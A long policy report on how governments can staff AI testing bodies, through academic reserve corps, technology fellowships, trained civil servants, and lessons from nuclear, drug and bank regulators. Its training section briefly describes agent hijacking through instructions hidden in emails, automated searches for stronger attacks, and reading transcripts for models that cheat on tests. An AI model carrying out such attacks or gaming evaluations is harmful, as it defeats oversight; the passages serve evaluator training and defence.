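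Borrowed staff also need security vetting. In a 2023 audit, the NSF Office of Inspector General told the agency to ensure that vetting concerns reached someone senior enough to resolve them. A Senate bill introduced in February 2026 includes research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside the federal government, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial site that summarises legislation. The bill would also set up an AI standards centre at NIST and extend NIST's authority to hire technical experts to 2035.

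### Which tasks academics can cover

Academics are probably strongest at designing evaluations, checking whether the statistics support a developer's claims, and investigating why a model behaved as it did. LawAI names university groups that study attacks on machine learning as a source of experts who could protect models or remove backdoors. It expects governments to depend more on people from companies for work such as blocking jailbreaks in deployed products.

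Elicitation is academics' clearest weakness. Universities rarely have the computing power to train models at the scale of a frontier developer, so few academics have recently seen how such models behave during training. They can learn a lot from open-weight models, and a government can give them access to closed ones. This helps them test finished models, but it doesn't replace experience of building one.

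### A reserve corps for emergencies

None of the American arrangements is quick enough for an emergency unless the agency has already prepared. LawAI therefore proposes a national AI reserve corps, a group of experts who would keep their normal jobs, get security clearances in advance, and train together perhaps twice a year. The government could then call them up within days. They would serve for up to 130 days a year as "special government employees", a status that has looser conflict-of-interest rules and lets people keep their outside salary. LawAI thinks this is its only proposal that might meet the need on its own.

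Former officials interviewed by LawAI warned that civilian reserves tend to coordinate poorly, because members come from different institutions and do not know the chain of command. Joint exercises might help, but many experts would have little reason to take part. Employers may also hold staff back when their own need for them is greatest. A university is unlikely to let a large share of its AI faculty leave at once, and a developer whose model caused a crisis would want to keep its best engineers.

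It is also unclear who should run the corps. LawAI considers four possible hosts and finds a drawback in each. The White House lacks the staff to run operations and may lose interest when priorities change. The Energy Department's main job is not emergency response. Several researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to work for the Department of Homeland Security. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has the expertise but is small and already has more work than it can easily manage.

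The corps would also recruit from developers, and LawAI wants companies to top up these members' government pay, including with shares. A reservist could then investigate an incident while the company responsible paid part of their salary. A government could avoid this by recruiting only from universities and non-profits, or by keeping developer staff off cases involving their employer. Either choice would leave the corps with fewer people who have recent experience of frontier models, and these people are the hardest to find in a crisis.

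## Science and technology fellowships as a way into government

A technology fellowship brings an outside expert into a government office, usually for one or two years. Fellows get a salary or stipend, often some training in how government works, and a chance to move into a permanent job. Most of them advise officials or build software, and few are known to test AI models. Five American schemes recruit different people and send them to different places:

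- The Science and Technology Policy Fellowships place scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, runs them.
- TechCongress, a non-profit, places technologists with members and committees of Congress.
- The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that dates from 2022, places experts in AI, biotechnology and similar fields in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.
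- The Presidential Innovation Fellows are established technologists who spend a year in a federal agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the government, runs the scheme.
- The US Tech Force is a two-year programme, mainly for engineers early in their careers. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel office, announced it in December 2025.

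### Size, length and pay

Most of these schemes are small. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, although TechCongress had aimed for 20. The Horizon Institute for Public Service was placing 35, its largest group yet, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. In April 2026 GSA announced 17 Presidential Innovation Fellows. In 2024 it had taken 21 and planned a separate AI group, according to its *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI*.

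The Tech Force is meant to be far larger, with a first cohort of roughly 1,000 people, as FedScoop reported at its launch. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, by comparison, hired about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. But it is unclear how many recruits the Tech Force has placed. In January 2026, OPM extended the application deadline, citing "tremendous interest" without saying how many people had applied, according to Wikipedia's *United States Tech Force*.

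In the table, a dash marks a gap in the available evidence.

| Scheme | Who pays | Latest cohort | Length | Placement | Share who stay in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS fellowships | Varies; companies helped fund a special AI cohort | – (six in the AI cohort) | Usually one year | Congress and agencies | – |
| TechCongress | TechCongress | 15 | Ten months for early-career fellows | Congress | 35 of 130 became congressional staff |
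| Horizon | Horizon | 35 | Up to two years | Congress, agencies and think tanks | No separate figure for government |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Federal government | 17 | One year | Ten agencies | – |
| US Tech Force | Federal government | About 1,000 planned | Two years | Agencies across government | Too early to know |

A non-profit can pay a fellow's salary so that the host office doesn't have to. The Horizon Institute for Public Service offers between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience. TechCongress pays early-career fellows at a rate of $73,500 a year and mid-career fellows $96,720, according to its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. The government's Tech Force expects to pay $150,000 to $200,000, Fortune (2025) reported, so many of its junior engineers would earn more than TechCongress's mid-career fellows.

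None of the schemes appears to publish the share of its fellows who have machine-learning skills. Most of Horizon's early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, but a background in AI can be in policy research rather than engineering. TechCongress has widened its recruitment to include experts in climate technology, criminal justice and space science. Its 2026 group includes an engineer with machine-learning experience and a cryptographer from LinkedIn, according to TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. The engineer went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on export controls and semiconductors.

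### How many fellows stay

TechCongress has the clearest evidence on retention. Of the 130 fellows it had placed by December 2025, 35 (27%) had become full-time congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Five of the 35 came from that year's group of 14. The count excludes fellows who moved to a federal agency, so it understates how many stayed in government, and it doesn't show how long they stayed.

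Horizon's figures are higher but cover much more than government. The job advertisement says a "large majority" of former fellows stay in policy and public service. Grantable's funding listing, *Horizon Fellowship*, puts the share who move into policy and government roles at more than 90%. Horizon's own call for applicants, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, gives 100%, but that includes people who went on to graduate study. All of these figures count a fellow who leaves a Senate office for a think tank as a success, even though the Senate has lost that person's expertise.

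The Tech Force will have no retention figure until its first two-year terms end, in about 2028. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, expects many recruits to leave for private companies then, but has also said he wants technical talent to be "resident in government long term", according to OPM. The government can meet that goal only if enough recruits stay or it keeps replacing those who leave.

### The cuts of 2025

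The Trump administration cut some of the staff these schemes had brought in. In February 2025, WIRED reported that the administration had dismissed Presidential Innovation Fellows along with other probationary and short-term workers, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. GSA also lost 18F, its in-house team of software specialists. Also in February 2025, Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows, a separate scheme that had brought early-career staff into government since 1977, according to Federal News Network's *Presidential Management Fellows ‘at a loss’ after Trump orders program’s elimination* (2025).

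Rashada Alexander, director of the AAAS fellowships, wrote in early 2025 that the changes were affecting current fellows, the incoming group and alumni (STPF Alumni, 2025). AAAS looked for private organisations to join a pilot fellowship outside the federal scheme. TechCongress was less exposed because it places people in Congress, and Horizon continued to grow.

The cuts also left fewer permanent jobs for fellows to move into. NIST lost 15% of its staff and the Energy Department 17%, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). The Partnership for Public Service found in *The Unraveling of Public Science* that 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the government between December 2024 and the end of 2025. Most of them probably did not work on AI, but there were far more of them than the 67 fellowship places that TechCongress,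 Horizon and the Presidential Innovation Fellows together account for in 2026.

### Asking better questions and running evaluations

Congressional fellows mostly help officials judge what other people tell them. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, such programmes aim to provide enough technical literacy to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. This is valuable to an office that otherwise depends on company briefings, but testing models takes different skills, such as getting a model to perform at its best or working out from thousands of transcripts whether it cheated.

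Nine of TechCongress' 15 fellows for 2026 have AI in their published list of subjects, alongside topics such as data privacy, energy and the future of work. None is listed as testing models.

TechCongress once tried to recruit people for work closer to model evaluation. In 2024 it announced a one-time, 12-month AI Safety Fellowship in federal agencies, with Commerce, State, Homeland Security and Energy as possible hosts. It stressed the government's role in setting reliable, reproducible criteria for evaluating models. The stipend was $190,000, about twice what TechCongress now pays its mid-career fellows in Congress, which suggests that people with these skills cost much more to hire. TechCongress wanted to show agencies that such posts were worth funding permanently. A similar TechCongress experiment in 2020 led the House of Representatives to create its own digital service, but it is not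 clear whether the AI fellowship led to any permanent posts.

Set against the six tasks of a testing programme, the schemes cover different parts of the work:

| Scheme | Tasks fellows could help with | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AAAS fellowships | Designing evaluations in biology or chemistry; reading safety documents | Few scientists will have tested frontier models |
| TechCongress | Reading safety documents; helping Congress write rules on model access | Congress does not run evaluations |
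| Horizon | Reading safety documents; negotiating access; designing biological evaluations | Fellows mainly do policy work |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Secure testing; the cybersecurity side of incidents | One-year terms, mostly on other projects |
| US Tech Force | Building test software; secure testing | Junior engineers would need training in elicitation |

This matching is an interpretation based on whom each scheme recruits and where it sends them. In the 2026 class of Presidential Innovation Fellows, three went to the cybersecurity division of CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency, and two went to NIST. FedScoop's list does not show whether the two at NIST work for its AI testing centre. Others went to offices that handle passports, geothermal energy and bridges.

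Elicitation is the hardest task to cover with fellows. A fellow with the right engineering background could learn it from colleagues, but would have little time left in a one-year term to use it. A testing body would get more from a two-year fellow who joins an existing team than from a group of fellows who have to build one.

### Philanthropic money behind Horizon

Horizon grew out of a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has focused much of its effort on catastrophic risks from AI. It set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon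 was paying fellows in several Senate offices working on AI legislation.

Critics, including Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that fellows would steer Congress towards speculative dangers and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Raji added that licensing advanced AI would entrench the biggest companies. Critics also objected to the funders' financial ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest.

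Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue policy goals, select people for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the organization had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and brought no shares in return, and that strict rules for frontier models would burden rich developers more than small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

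These replies answer only part of the criticism. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Moskovitz's promise removes a motive for personal gain, but his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic prospered. On the other hand, the companies with ties to Open Philanthropy were divided over the licensing that critics feared. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it.

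Later reporting raised suspicions that fellows had influenced policy but did not prove it. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Republican senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. Horizon told the newspaper that host offices decide what fellows do, and a person close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and export controls.

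It is also hard to tell who funds Horizon today. It received about $30.1 million from 2022 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave $11.8 million of that. More than half came through large donor-advised funds, which can pass on gifts without naming the original donors. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, but an individual with shares in an AI developer could still give through such a fund. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico there should be full disclosure of where fellows come from.

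For a testing body, the financial ties matter more than the interest in catastrophic risk. A fellow whose salary depends on an investor in Anthropic should not be judging Anthropic's model. Concern about dangerous capabilities creates no obvious conflict, because testing for them is already the body's job.

### Company money and the Tech Force

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia have also paid for fellows more directly, giving substantial support to an AAAS "rapid response cohort" of six AI fellows in Congress, according to a Politico article reposted on belfry.rip. Horizon is financially linked to both AAAS and TechCongress, which Zwetsloot and Levine had pointed to as other organisations that fund congressional fellows. It has given TechCongress $240,000 and AAAS $150,000, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

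The government pays Tech Force recruits, but partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, provide mentoring and training (Built In, *The Government Is Offering $200K Tech Jobs*). OPM promises recruits an exclusive recruiting fair with the partners at the end of their two years (*Making Government Cool Again*). Kupor told potential applicants that Mark Zuckerberg and other technology chiefs would be "clamoring" for them (MeriTalk, *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent*). The companies have made no firm agreement to hire anyone, according to TechInformed.

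Partner companies can also send engineering managers on two-year leaves of absence. Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025) identified this as a source of conflicts of interest. Kupor replied in Fortune that these managers will be full-time government employees subject to ethics rules. However, they will not have to sell their shares, and keeping them off cases that involve their employer would be as hard as it is with professors who have ties to developers.

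### When a fellowship becomes lateral hiring

One Horizon fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before joining Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, which was developing a plan to license AI companies. This amounted to hiring from an AI company, with a non-profit paying the salary. The fellow may have been well qualified, but the arrangement did not give the Senate expertise from outside the AI companies.

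A Tech Force manager on leave from an AI developer could be less independent than someone who resigns from one to join the government. The manager keeps their shares and expects to return to the company, while someone who resigns may have to sell theirs. Britain's technology department offers comparable fellowships for year-long secondments from industry, according to Transformer.

Early-career recruits are a more difficult case. An engineer who joins the Tech Force from university has no former employer to protect, and the government gains someone it would otherwise have had to recruit from industry later. But the engineer's most likely next employer may be a partner developer, as the recruiting fair makes clear from the start. A testing body could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping fellows off evaluations of companies where they have applied for jobs and by making them wait before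 joining a developer they have tested. The waiting period would make the posts harder to fill, however, because a quick route into a well-paid job is part of what the Tech Force offers.

A permanent post would give fellows a reason to stay. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, welcomes privately funded fellowships but asks, in Transformer, why Congress relies on them when it could hire experts itself. Congress used to employ its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it in the 1990s. By one estimate, an equivalent today might cost close to $100 million. Zwetsloot has also said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, and that he hopes fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary.

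## Training career civil servants: measurement scientists and regulators' data teams

Governments can also build technical teams from permanent staff. The US measurement agency NIST has tested software with such staff for decades, and Britain, France and the EU have set up teams of data scientists to help their regulators since 2019. Most of these people already had technical degrees when they joined, so the four cases are good evidence that a government can recruit technologists without hiring from AI developers, but weaker evidence that it can train existing officials to evaluate frontier models.

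### Blind testing at NIST

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has compared search systems at its Text Retrieval Conference since 1992 and has tested face-recognition software since 2000. In the face-recognition tests, companies submit their software and NIST runs it on images the companies have never seen, so they cannot tune it to the test. This precaution matters more for language models, because a model may have learned the answers to a public test from its training data.

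In July 2026 the laboratory launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the same method to AI models. According to a NIST road map (2026), an outside organisation gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers and researchers then submit models, and NIST runs them all on the hidden data and scores them in the same way. It publishes the scores with a measure of their uncertainty.

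AITE is still small: it opened with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tasks eventually, but its *AITE FAQ* warns that results on the current few may not carry over to new data or tasks.

Developers can choose not to participate, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive, so a worrying model gets no priority. AITE also compares models under the same conditions, whereas elicitation adapts the conditions to each model. A scientist who is good at standardized comparison has useful habits for elicitation but still has to learn it.

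NIST divides its AI work along similar lines. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) assigned tests of frontier models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities to CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called. CAISI has agreements with developers for privileged access to their models. The Information Technology Laboratory works on measurement more broadly, including tests of AI-generated text, images, video and code. This work can be slow, and NIST did not publish the results of a 2024 pilot on generated text until June 2025. NIST also has a staffing problem, despite its long experience of testing. In the same presentation, it asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

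### How three regulators' teams found their staff

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) launched its Data, Technology and Analytics unit in February 2019. By May, it had recruited 15 data scientists in six months (CMA, 2019). Some were recent postgraduates in subjects such as physics and economics, and others had worked in commercial data science. The team had grown to 20 by October, according to the CMA's *Tech insights and agile working in the data unit* (2019).

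Hunt (2022), who founded the unit, wrote in *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* that it had almost 50 staff, including behavioural scientists and specialists in digital forensics, a skill the authority already had. Hunt found it easier than expected to hire talented people. The unit advertised many jobs at once, so applicants were more likely to find one that suited them, and it used coding tests wherever possible. The public mission appealed most to people early in their careers. The authority's legal powers also helped with hiring, because they gave technologists access to data that no other organisation could get.

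Managers were harder to find, since few people combine technical knowledge with leadership and an understanding of competition law. Hunt had also assumed that data scientists would enjoy joining investigations, but most wanted to write code. The unit therefore created a separate "technology insight" team to study how companies' systems work and explain them to lawyers and economists. Its members have backgrounds in law and economics as well as computing, and some already worked at the CMA. This is the closest of the four cases to retraining career officials. An AI testing body could divide its work the same way, with one group building tests and another questioning developers about their safety documents.

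France chose to share one team among many regulators. The Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN) works for ministries and independent authorities that oversee digital platforms. It had about twenty experts around the time of its 2021 report, according to the Ministry of Culture. PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023* describes a team of data scientists and developers with doctorates or engineering degrees, and says the team reached its original staffing target that year. Sharing saves each regulator from building its own team, but demand has outgrown PEReN's staff, so it has had to choose between projects. It also had no budget line of its own and relied on a directorate of the economy ministry to pay its staff.

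The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is part of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The original plan was for 30 experts, ten of whom had been hired when Innovation Origins reported on it. Its staff includes data scientists, AI experts, social scientists and lawyers, according to CDE Almería's *European Commission launches European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*. ECAT has also borrowed officials from national governments for inspections, as the Joint Research Centre's *Seconded National Experts* shows. In 2026 the Joint Research Centre advertised a data scientist's job at ECAT for €4,449 to €6,444 a month.

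### What the teams have produced

The CMA's work shows that outsiders can challenge a technology company's account of its own systems. For a study of digital advertising, the unit analysed more than four terabytes of data from Google and Bing. A data engineer who already knew something about online tracking proposed a new line of investigation and wrote the report's annex on it. Later, three members of the unit joined the team investigating Google's plan to replace third-party cookies, the files that let advertisers follow people between websites. Google made commitments about how it would develop the new technology, and the CMA took on a monitoring role. Hunt says technologists made the investigation faster and more robust, though he was describing his own unit.

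French law lets PEReN collect public data from online services for experiments if it notifies the company first and later destroys the data. In 2023 it used this power to test several commercial language models through black-box access. It found that the measures and datasets in the scientific literature varied in usefulness, and that auditors needed new ones designed for black-box tests, especially when a model is only one part of a larger product. A 2024 law extended the power to cover providers of AI systems, and a decree from the French government (2025) set out rules for the data collection.

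PEReN did this cheaply. It launched about 70 projects in 2023, three times as many as in 2021, without outside contractors or proprietary software. It bought enough computing for about 90% of its regular needs and used a public supercomputer for the rest. It also helped ECAT and another part of the Commission organise a hackathon in February 2024 to develop open-source tools for studying platforms' algorithms.

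| Team | Size | Where staff came from | Work closest to AI testing | Evidence on retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | – | Career measurement scientists | Blind tests of AI models | NIST as a whole lost 15% of its staff in the recent cuts |
| CMA data unit | Almost 50 in 2022 | Postgraduates, commercial data scientists and some existing officials | Analysis of companies' data and algorithms | Annual turnover of 8.3% to 16.8% across the whole authority |
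| PEReN | About 20 in 2021 | Engineers and people with doctorates | Black-box tests of language models | – |
| ECAT | 30 planned at its founding | Contract staff and seconded national officials | Evaluations of platforms' algorithms | A similar post has a six-year limit |

A dash marks missing evidence. None of the work described here required staff to get an unreleased model to show a dangerous ability, which is the hardest part of frontier testing.

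### Learning to use AI and learning to test it

Governments often use "AI training" to mean both teaching staff to use AI tools and teaching them to evaluate AI models, but these are different skills. NIST has an internal programme to help its staff adopt AI, with hackathons, office hours and training for particular careers. The tools include coding assistants and meeting transcription software. An official could become very good at using them without learning how to tell whether a model's test score is reliable.

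NIST's guidance for evaluators is much closer to what a testing body needs. The draft AI 800-2 covers how to make automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible, and AI 800-3 covers statistical models for analysing results. In August 2026 NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). These documents could form a syllabus, but trainees would still need practice on real models with someone to correct their mistakes.

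Published training figures can be a poor guide to skill. The CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* lists 1,168 attendees on core learning programmes, 26 graduates on a three-year rotation scheme and 23 apprentices, but these figures cover every subject and measure participation. A testing body could learn more about trainees' skill by giving them an old evaluation with known faults and counting how many of the faults they find. Nuclear and bank regulators already require inspectors and examiners to qualify before they work alone.

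### From statistician or security officer to evaluator

An official who already knows statistics or cybersecurity could probably do useful work within six months. The timings here are estimates based on what each task requires, because the four teams' results do not measure how long such training takes.

In the first three months, the official would learn enough programming to run existing tests on an open-weight model, with help from public guides such as AISI's Engineering Playbook. A statistician would quickly see how uncertain many scores are. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that solves 30 of 50 tasks scores 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks. Running the same 50 tasks ten times is no substitute, because the result still depends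 on which 50 tasks the designers chose.

Trainees could spend the next three months reading transcripts. Each trainee and an experienced evaluator would separately label the same sample for refusals, broken tools and cheating, then discuss where they disagreed. This teaches judgement as well as procedure, since an agent that exploits a flaw in the test may still get a good final score.

A security officer could start with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. To test for this, CAISI built a simulated set of Google office tools, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and published improved test code. A trainee could repeat the published attacks before writing new ones. CAISI has also found that standard security tests often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. Its automated system searches for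 stronger attacks by refining the most effective ones. Learning to keep searching after a first attack fails is good preparation for elicitation.

Designing a new evaluation takes longer, probably one to three years of supervised work alongside biologists or other specialists. Research on new methods takes longer still. PEReN planned to take on a doctoral student in autumn 2024 to work on auditing large language models, and a French doctorate usually lasts about three years. Career officials can learn to lead this work, as Nate Burnikell did at AISI, though he had experienced specialists around him.

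Some knowledge seems to require experience of training large models. Officials can practise fine-tuning on open-weight models, and a public supercomputer would allow somewhat larger experiments. But this would not prepare them well to judge whether a developer's account of a huge training run is plausible, or whether strange behaviour came from the original training or from later tuning. A career team would still need a few members who have trained large models, or regular access to such people.

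### Whether trained staff leave

The main objection to training officials is that they will leave for higher pay as soon as they become useful. The pay gap does give them a reason to leave. Median pay and benefits at the CMA were about £67,000 in the year to March 2026, or $87,000 at $1.30 to the pound, which is less than a fifth of the American median for software engineers at AI companies. Hunt wrote that many of his former colleagues in financial regulation had moved to big technology companies. He also found that most of the unit's technologists saw their careers in data or engineering and did not expect to stay in competition work.

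The CMA's turnover figures are less alarming. In 2024–25, 8.3% of its permanent staff left. The following year 16.8% left, or 9.6% excluding voluntary redundancies, according to the CMA. If a team of 20 evaluators lost 9.6% of its original members each year, about 15 would remain after three years. At twice that rate, 10 or 11 would remain, and the team would be replacing people about as fast as it could train them to design evaluations.

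The rate for AI evaluators could well be higher, because the CMA's figures cover lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technologists. Even so, more than two-fifths of that year's departures came from a scheme the authority set up to shrink its workforce. Menon (2026) reported in *Digital markets unit at UK’s CMA has shrunk since getting powers* that staffing at the authority's Digital Markets Unit, a separate team that oversees the largest technology companies, also fell by 16% after it gained new legal powers. Governments can lose trained staff through their own cuts as well as to companies that pay more.

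Contract rules can have the same effect. In 2025, the Joint Research Centre advertised a research post with a three-year contract, renewable to a maximum of six years. If ECAT's evaluators are on the same terms, some will have to leave just as they become experienced enough to train others. A testing body could avoid this by offering permanent contracts and a senior technical grade without management duties. Interesting work also helps keep staff, and Hunt's unit considered this when choosing projects.

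When staff leave for a developer, an agency has to protect its independence as well as fill the vacancy. The CMA checks many of its leavers' new jobs for conflicts of interest. In 2025 to 2026 it handled 90 applications, set conditions on 29 and found none unsuitable. A body that tests frontier models has more reason to be strict, because a departing evaluator may know how the next test works.

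## How nuclear, drug and bank regulators built their own expert staff

American regulators of nuclear power, medicines and banks have kept permanent expert staffs for decades, even though the companies they oversee usually pay more and know their own products better. They have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI testing bodies have, and their histories show how long such a staff takes to build and who can pay for it. Even with expert staff, bank regulators acted too late to prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, though examiners had found many of its problems.

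### Nuclear power: inspectors at the plant

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, its first staff came from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both developed and regulated reactors until Congress split it up in 1974. The NRC therefore had experienced licensing and inspection staff from the start, though they had learned the job in an agency that also promoted nuclear power.

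Nuclear inspectors originally worked from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). A two-year trial that began in June 1974 moved two inspectors to locations where they could cover four reactor sites. In *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977), Volgenau, the NRC's head of inspection, recommended putting inspectors on site full-time. The commissioners agreed, and the first 20 "resident inspectors" started in 1978.

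The NRC planned to have 49 inspectors on site by the end of September 1979 but had only 40. In a staff paper, the NRC blamed administrative problems and the accident at Three Mile Island that March, which had pulled people away. The accident also made the programme more urgent. By 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Full coverage took about seven years from the start of the trial, even though the NRC already employed inspectors it could move.

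In December 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the company has fixed earlier problems. Plant employees can also bring safety concerns to them. The inspectors therefore learn how a company behaves from day to day, which an AI evaluator cannot learn from a week or two with a finished model.

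Some inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) served in the Navy's nuclear programme, some worked in the nuclear industry and others came straight from college. The NRC hires from the companies it regulates, but it puts those recruits through the same qualification as everyone else. Training starts on an inspector's first day and covers law, technical knowledge, inspection practice and personal skills, according to the NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023). The agency has its own technical training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee.

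Trainees record their progress in a qualification journal. A board of at least three people then examines how they would handle situations likely to arise at a plant. In a newer version of the programme, the NRC lets trainees who have passed the early stages do basic inspection tasks on their own as apprentices at a site while they finish qualifying. Qualified inspectors take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years.

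The NRC also tries to stop inspectors from getting too close to the plant's staff. Inspectors must disclose existing relationships with plant employees, and the agency discourages them from attending the same social events as those employees. They can stay at one plant for at most seven years. The limit used to be five, and when the NRC (1997) was preparing to extend it, its staff said the shorter limit seemed to have helped keep inspectors objective. The longer limit gives up some of that independence so that inspectors can use their knowledge of a plant for longer.

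The NRC pays outside specialists to do research, including the Energy Department's national laboratories. For example, Sandia National Laboratories developed MELCOR for the NRC to simulate severe reactor accidents. Programs like this let the NRC check a company's safety calculations without relying on the company's own software. A 1990 law made the NRC recover nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses, so the industry pays for most of this research.

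### The NRC's losses since 2024

Industry fees have not protected the NRC from losing staff. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) reports a net loss of about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a commentary that plays down the damage, cites GAO's report as showing a fall from 2,957 staff to 2,477. The share of staff leaving each year rose from 7.6% to 12.4% in fiscal year 2025, but the agency dismissed only four people.

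The NRC has lost expertise out of proportion to the number of people who left. In May 2026 commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that many of the 510 people who had left in the previous 16 months were senior staff and subject experts. The agency had hired 59 people in that time. Crowell expected "interns and fellows" to replace the most experienced staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

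In July 2024 Congress let the NRC hire some people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses, to help it compete for staff. By July 2026 the agency had given 18 people a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses, an average of about $18,600, and had not used the other two powers. Officials told GAO that they had been reorganising the agency and still had to work out which skills it lacked. But GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) had already described difficulty in hiring and keeping the staff needed to license advanced reactors.

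People disagree about whether the staff losses have made the NRC less effective. A Freedom Bunker commentary points out that most of the officials and outsiders GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or the speed of reviews. It adds that the NRC grew to about 4,000 employees by 2010 to handle an expected wave of applications, most of which came to nothing. More recently, a smaller NRC took 14 months to approve construction of a new type of small reactor, four months ahead of schedule. This shows that it can still be fast, but not whether its reviewers are catching as many mistakes. GAO thinks it is too soon to tell whether simpler procedures will make up for the lost staff.

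The White House has proposed cutting another 196 NRC posts, or 7% of the workforce, in fiscal year 2027. A May 2025 executive order also requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce the deadline by limiting the fees it can recover, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The agency could therefore lose income if its reviewers need more time to resolve a safety question.

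### Medicines: companies pay for faster reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recruited its experts from established professions, including medicine, pharmacology, chemistry and statistics. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had taught at a university, joined in 1960 and soon received an application to sell thalidomide. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete and asked for more evidence, which kept the drug off the American market until doctors elsewhere had linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for approval.

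This gave FDA reviewers great power over companies, but the agency had too few reviewers. Between 1980 and 1992 the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug, according to Olson (2002). AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies complained. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which made companies pay towards reviews in return for faster decisions. The plan was to hire about 600 more reviewers and support staff over five years.

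The FDA had opposed such fees for decades. In their history of the fees, Woodcock and Junod describe a 1983 study in which the agency repeated its doubts about whether charging companies was wise or practical. The law allowed the FDA to collect fees only if Congress kept its own funding above a set level. Without this condition, Congress could have replaced public funding with the companies' money, and the FDA would have gained no extra reviewers.

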